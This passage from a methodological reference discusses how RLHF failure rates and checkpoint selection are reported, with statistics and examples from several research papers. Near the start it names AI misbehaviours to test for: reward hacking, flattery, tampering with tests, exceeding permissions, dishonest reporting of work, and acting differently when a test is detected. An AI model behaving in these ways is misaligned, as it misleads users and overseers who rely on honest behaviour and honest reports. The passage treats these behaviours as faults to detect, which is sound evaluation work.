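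The list of faults should start with whatever the training signal might have encouraged. A reward based on user ratings might encourage flattery and agreement with false claims. A reward for coding might encourage tampering with tests, even when the solution is correct. A model that acts on a user's behalf should also be checked for exceeding its permissions and reporting its work dishonestly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users and misbehaviour in realistic work settings. A chatbot that cannot take actions needs fewer of these checks.

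Detecting rare faults requires a large test. If a checkpoint shows no faults in n independent answers, its true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. A team that wants to rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent therefore needs about 3,000 answers with no faults. The answers should come from realistic prompts, including ones that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, because a model that would tamper with a test will look honest if it never has the chance.

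Rare faults are easier to miss when a team searches several checkpoints for a clean one. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a fault rate of 1 per cent and the team examines 100 answers from each. If the results are independent, there is about a 99 per cent chance that at least one checkpoint will show no faults. The team therefore has to retest the chosen checkpoint on new prompts for faults as well as average quality.

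Even a large test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi. Prompts that resemble ordinary use reduce this problem, but a team can't be sure they remove it.

The limits only cover faults that someone thought to list, so people should also use the chosen checkpoint freely before release and have the authority to hold it back and ask for a new test if something seems wrong. With GPT-4o, the testers' unease could have prompted a sycophancy test before the launch instead of after it.

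## Why claims that RLHF "mostly works" are hard to compare

No published study seems to have trained many RLHF policies and reported what share of the runs never produced an acceptable model. Many results support the weaker claim that quality tends to rise before reward hacking sets in. Readers can mistake these results for success rates because some include a percentage or the word "most", but the percentages measure different things and few are percentages of runs.

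### What the published claims count

OpenAI's best-known evidence for RLHF is that people preferred the answers of its largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. That figure is a share of answer comparisons, so it doesn't measure how often training runs succeed. If OpenAI had trained the same policy ten times and nine of the runs had collapsed, the model from the remaining run could still have been preferred 85 per cent of the time.

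Gao and colleagues come closer to the question because they tracked quality during training. But they set no minimum for how much the gold score had to rise, and they found the peak by looking at the gold score, which a team working with real preferences does not have. Their results also depend on which reward models they included. A survey with many reward models trained on too few comparisons would probably find many runs without a good checkpoint.

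Rafailov and colleagues did compare whole runs, though with DPO and related methods. They found that most loosely constrained runs peaked early, but this only describes timing, and a run that peaks early may never be good enough.

| | Ouyang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Rafailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | People usually prefer the trained model's answers | Quality rises before it falls | Most loosely constrained runs peak early |
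| Unit | Pairs of answers | Average score along a training curve | Runs with different settings |
| Pass bar | None, only a comparison with GPT-3 | None, only a comparison with the starting model | None, only a comparison with later checkpoints |
| Choice of checkpoint | Fixed training length | Highest gold score, in hindsight | Highest GPT-4 win rate, in hindsight |
| Number of runs | One main model per size | Curves for different reward models, not a sample of repeated runs | At most 21 combinations of method and constraint at the largest size |
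| Left out | Any runs that OpenAI tried and did not use | Human judges and most tuning choices | Human judges and training against a separate reward model |

The 60 per cent in *EvalStop* is a simulator setting, and Abahana's 14.45 per cent is a share of answers to single prompts. Neither is a failure rate for RLHF runs, although both look even more like one than the previous figures do.

### How papers choose the checkpoint they score

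Researchers who do count runs may still score them at different points in training. Several papers from 2026 show how much this choice varies. None of their experiments trained a policy against a reward model fitted to human preferences, but an RLHF team also has to choose when to score a run.

One option is to score every run at the same step. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this in *GCPO* when they test whether training on one task harms performance on others. Their method keeps weight updates away from the directions that matter most in the original model's weight matrices. They score every method and all three seeds at step 250 for mathematics, step 100 for coding and step 150 for tool use. They state this rule only for these cross-task tests, not for their main results.

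Comparing methods at a fixed step prevents a team from picking a lucky checkpoint, but the choice of step can favour one method. A method that peaks at step 100 and then declines will look bad at step 250. In this comparison, plain GRPO also had a learning rate ten times that of three other methods, so 250 steps did not amount to the same training for each. The team kept at most one checkpoint per run, which makes it hard to compare the methods at another step.

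The main results in *GCPO* are reported as averages, but they also show how many runs failed. On mathematics, plain GRPO lowered GLM4-9B's score from 66.5 per cent to an average of 59.4, with a standard deviation of 1.8 over three seeds. With that average and spread, no run can have scored above about 62, so all three must have scored below the starting model. The same reasoning applies to coding, where the average fell from 76.6 to 72.4. In the other four combinations of model and task, all the GRPO runs must have beaten the starting model.

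Plain GRPO failed in 6 of 18 runs (33 per cent) when the starting model's score was the pass mark. All six failures came from two of the six combinations of model and task, so the rate reflects the mix of combinations more than the risk in any one of them. The evidence for some of these failures is also thin, because Yang and colleagues tested coding on only 17 problems and the average loss there was less than one problem.

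With a separate selection set, researchers can keep the best checkpoint from each run. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, used one when they trained models to understand implied meanings, such as a remark about a creased shirt that is really a request to iron it. They saved a checkpoint at every step and scored each on the same 600 questions. The model had written these in a new round of question generation, and the team removed any that appeared in the training data. They chose the checkpoint with the most correct answers, or the later one if there was a tie.

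This keeps the four benchmarks that Park and colleagues report out of the selection. The weak point is the judge, because the same language model marked the selection questions and supplied the training reward. It agreed with human labels on 80 of the 100 answers checked. If training had exploited the judge's mistakes, the selection rule would have favoured the same exploits. The benchmarks could have revealed a bad choice only after the team had made it.

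Repeating the training also changed how the results compare with human performance. On a test of indirect yes-or-no answers, the main 14-billion-parameter model scored 86.5 per cent, just above the human estimate of 86.2, but the average over three training runs was 85.1, just below it. The order was the same on a second benchmark, which tests figures of speech in which one thing stands for another. The main model scored 80.3, people scored 80.0 and the three-run average was 79.8. All these gaps are small enough to be chance, so the main model's results are not good evidence that the method reaches human level.

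Researchers can also use a selection set to find a fair starting point for a comparison. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, tested whether reinforcement learning reduces the variety of solutions a model finds in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They chose step 25 from a public series of GRPO checkpoints because it was the earliest to give more than 90 per cent of its answers in a valid format on 300 validation problems. They then compared it with step 450 on 135 other problems.

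They also trained their own model with PPO, and the best checkpoint of that run depends on how people will use the model. These are some of the published results, on 150 problems:

| Step | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts | Share of all valid solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5% | 41.6% | 18.9% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
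| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

A team that needs one good answer would keep step 150, but one that can generate and check hundreds of answers would keep step 50. If the bar for success is 30 per cent on single attempts, the run counts as an endpoint failure, even though it contains a good checkpoint.

The size of the reported change also depends on the starting point. Zhou and Li write that single-attempt accuracy rose more than fiftyfold between steps 50 and 275, but by their own figures it rose less than sixfold. A fiftyfold rise is consistent with measuring from step 25. They report that the share of valid solutions found fell by 67 per cent from step 50, but from step 25 it fell by 41 per cent.

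Other papers choose the checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) did this with GRAFT, a method that trains two models together and has each learn from the other's attempts when all of its own attempts at a problem fail. The paper tested each model on five mathematics benchmarks every five steps, picked the checkpoint with the highest average, and reported its score on those benchmarks. It describes this as common practice and used the same rule for every method.

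Before reporting a score, Jang and colleagues had the chosen checkpoint answer all the questions again five times. That removes luck in how the model happened to answer, but not luck in which questions the benchmarks contain. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 questions each, but each makes up a fifth of the average, so one more correct answer on either adds 0.67 points to the average, about 17 times as much as on the largest benchmark. Choosing among the roughly 34 checkpoints in a 174-step run therefore likely inflates the score somewhat. But selection probably did not create GRAFT's advantage over ordinary GRPO, because the advantage lasted through most of training.

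The margins of error in the main results are also easy to misread, because they come from testing one trained model repeatedly and don't include variation between training runs. For ordinary GRPO on the model SmolLM3, the standard deviation was 0.49 points over repeated tests but 1.48 points across three training runs. With three training runs per method, GRAFT's average gain over GRPO fell from 2.1 points to 1.9.

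The published computing totals leave out the computing used to select checkpoints this way. If each interim test used eight answers per question, as the final tests did, choosing a checkpoint took about 237,000 answers per run, compared with about 178,000 for training.

### An average that describes no run

Like the choice of checkpoint, averaging over seeds makes results hard to compare, because it can hide large differences between runs. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (Pant, Tonmoy and Fu, 2026) gives the result for every seed. It also used Countdown, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and verifiable rewards for 1,600 updates. With plain GRPO, two of the four seeds scored 43.2 and 47.0 per cent, while the other two both scored 7.7 per cent.

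The average is 26.4 per cent, but no run scored within 16 points of it. Each score comes from 1,000 problems, which gives a sampling error of less than 2 points, so the gap between the high and low scores is too large to be sampling error. The published standard deviation of 21.6 does not help much either, because a reader would assume that scores are spread around 26, with some close to it. Pant and colleagues warn that the results fall into two clusters, and they confirm that the two identical low scores come from separate runs.

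They compared plain GRPO with two schedules that move from easy problems to hard ones. One schedule is fixed in advance, while the other speeds up or slows down according to the model's progress. On average scores, the adaptive schedule comes first and plain GRPO last. The failure counts depend on the pass bar:

| | Plain GRPO | Fixed schedule | Adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.4% | 35.0% | 42.4% |
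| Failures with a bar of 20% | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Failures with a bar of 40% | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Failures with a bar of 45% | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

With a low bar, the schedules seem to prevent failed runs. With a bar of 40 per cent they make no difference, and with a bar of 45 per cent the fixed schedule does worse than plain GRPO. A researcher who chose the bar after seeing the scores could support any of these conclusions. The adaptive schedule also had a small advantage because the team had used one of the four seeds to tune it.

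Pant and colleagues plot training progress only for the adaptive schedule, so readers can't tell whether the plain GRPO runs that scored low never had a good checkpoint or had one and then degraded.

A team that trains fewer seeds could miss the split. If each run is equally likely to land in either cluster, a quarter of teams that train three seeds will see all three land in the same one. Half of those teams would report that GRPO works reliably on this task, and the other half would report that it doesn't work at all.

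Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed better ways to report such results in 2021, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. One is the performance profile, a graph of the share of runs that score above each level. Readers can choose their own passing score and find the failure rate, which is one minus the height of the curve at that score. For plain GRPO, the curve would be flat between 7.7 and 43.2 per cent, which would make the two clusters obvious.

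They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This works well for keeping a few extreme results from dominating a comparison between algorithms, but it measures failure poorly because it discards the worst quarter of the runs. For the four plain GRPO scores it is 25.5 per cent, which is not close to any run's score either.

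### How much a few runs can rule out

Agarwal and colleagues were mainly concerned that researchers were drawing firm conclusions from a handful of runs. They trained several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and found that comparing average scores alone could be quite misleading. They therefore argue for publishing intervals alongside the averages.

The same problem affects claims that a method never failed. Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with n successes, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

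p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all successful | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A team with five good runs out of five therefore cannot rule out that its method fails almost half the time. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of about one in seven. A team would need 59 successes in a row to show that at most 5 per cent of runs fail, and few teams could afford that many runs with a large model.

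Comparing two methods takes even more runs. Suppose one method fails in none of five runs and another fails in two of five. If the methods were equally reliable, two failures among the ten runs would both come from the second method about 22 per cent of the time. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only if the second method failed in four of its five runs, since all four failures would come from that method about 2 per cent of the time. With 20 runs each, five failures against none would be about as convincing.

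These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but seeds that all collapse together are not. Twenty successful seeds with one reward model are also weak evidence of how runs with another reward model will turn out. To estimate how often RLHF fails in general, a team would have to vary the reward model, the preference data and the settings.

### Which runs belong in the denominator

To calculate a failure rate, a team has to decide what counts as a run. Counting only completed runs would exclude unstable runs like those that Bai and colleagues stopped early, even though they are the clearest failures.

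Restarts also make these claims hard to compare. When a run degrades, a team may go back to an earlier checkpoint, lower the learning rate and continue. If the result is good, the project succeeded only after the settings changed, so counting just the final outcome makes the original settings look more reliable than they were.

Suppose a team launches 12 runs. It abandons two and restarts two others from earlier checkpoints after they degrade. Both restarted runs end well. Of the remaining eight, one finishes below the pass bar. The team had also done 20 shorter runs earlier to choose its settings, and 11 of those were below the bar.

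| Runs that the team counts | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs, with restarts as successes | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| All 12 launched, with restarts as successes | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| All 12 launched, with restarts as failures | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| All 12 launched and the 20 tuning runs, with restarts as failures | 16 of 32 | 50% |

Each rate has a reasonable use. The 25 per cent is relevant to someone who plans to copy the team's whole procedure, including its supervision, and the 42 per cent to someone who wants to start a run and leave it alone. The 50 per cent describes the experience of getting the method working, so it is most relevant to people who will have to find their own settings. The 10 per cent is the easiest to publish and the least useful, because it excludes runs for going badly.

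Tuning runs should usually be reported separately, since a team makes them partly to find out where training breaks. Counting them with the final runs would penalize a team for exploring widely, while leaving them out would hide how narrow the range of working settings is. Jang and colleagues handled one tuning choice well by choosing a threshold on one pair of models and keeping it fixed for the other two pairs, so readers can look separately at the results that tuning did not affect.

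Repeated rounds of RLHF are also hard to count, because they may not be independent attempts. If each round starts from the previous round's policy, any reward model exploits that policy has learned carry over. Restarting each round from the base policy, the most robust option in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, makes the rounds more like separate runs, though they still share comparison data.

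A failure rate depends on whether failures are counted per round or per project. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of damaging the policy, regardless of what happened before, and later rounds never repair the damage, a three-round project ends badly 27 per cent of the time. One team could report a failure rate of 10 per cent per round and another 27 per cent per project for the same training. If later rounds repair some of the damage, as new human feedback might, the project rate will be lower.

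### When early stopping explains the improvement

Differences in reporting can change which methods researchers trust. In their Atari study, Agarwal and colleagues found that differences in evaluation protocol could explain most of the gains that two newer algorithms, CURL and SUNRISE, seemed to show over an older one. For example, reporting the best score reached during training gives a higher number than reporting the final score, even if the algorithm is no better.

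Research on image classifiers offers a larger example. Adversarial training aims to make a classifier resist tiny changes to a picture that are designed to fool it. The basic method trains the classifier on pictures altered in this way, and researchers had published a series of algorithms that seemed to improve on it. In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter re-examined the basic method in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* and found that the classifier's accuracy on altered test pictures got substantially worse late in training, while its accuracy on the training pictures kept improving.

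Stopping the basic method early matched the gains of virtually all the newer algorithms, so the published comparisons couldn't establish whatever merits those algorithms may have had.

Comparisons of methods that claim to prevent reward hacking could also depend on when training stops. If ordinary RLHF keeps degrading while a new method's quality stays level, the new method will win at the last checkpoint, and the gap will grow the longer both runs continue. A fair test would let both runs stop early, using the same selection rule and evaluation budget. If the gap then disappears, the new method has not produced a better model, though it has usefully made it easier to decide when to stop.

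The results in *GCPO* show how large this effect might be. On mathematics with GLM4-9B, the new method scored 74.6 per cent and plain GRPO 59.4, a lead of about 15 points. But the starting model scored 66.5, so keeping it instead of the GRPO-trained model would have closed nearly half the gap, and a good intermediate checkpoint might have closed more. The new method's lead over its strongest rival in that test was only 2.2 points. Yang and colleagues tested accuracy every five steps during training, so they could have compared the best checkpoints if they had saved them.

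The precedent applies only partly to RLHF. Rice and colleagues could measure the decline directly because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. In RLHF, if the judge used for early stopping shares the reward model's errors, early stopping would help the ordinary run less than it should, and the new method would look better than it is.

### What two comparable claims would need to report

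Most of these problems come from missing information rather than bad experiments. The table is this reference's proposal, not an existing standard, for the minimum that a claim about RLHF failures should include. The example uses the failure counts from the earlier set of 20 runs, and the other details are invented.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | How many the team launched, completed, restarted and abandoned, with tuning runs listed separately | 20 launched and completed, none restarted, 15 tuning runs |
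| Settings | The number of reward models and settings, with the seeds and failures for each | 4 reward models with 5 seeds each |
| Length | Planned updates, the save interval and any early stops | 1,200 updates, saved every 200 |
| Pass bar | The lowest acceptable quality and the limits on serious faults, set before training | People prefer the model to the starting model at least 60% of the time, and at most 1% of its answers are dangerous |
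| Selection | The rule, the judge, the questions and the number of candidates | Highest score from a separate judge on 500 questions, 6 candidates |
| Final test | New questions and a judge that played no part in training or selection | Human ratings on 1,000 new prompts |
| Result | Endpoint, selected-checkpoint and best-checkpoint failures, with a margin of error and every run's score | 11, 7 and 4 of 20; for the selected checkpoints, 35%, with a 95% interval of 15 to 59% if the runs are independent |
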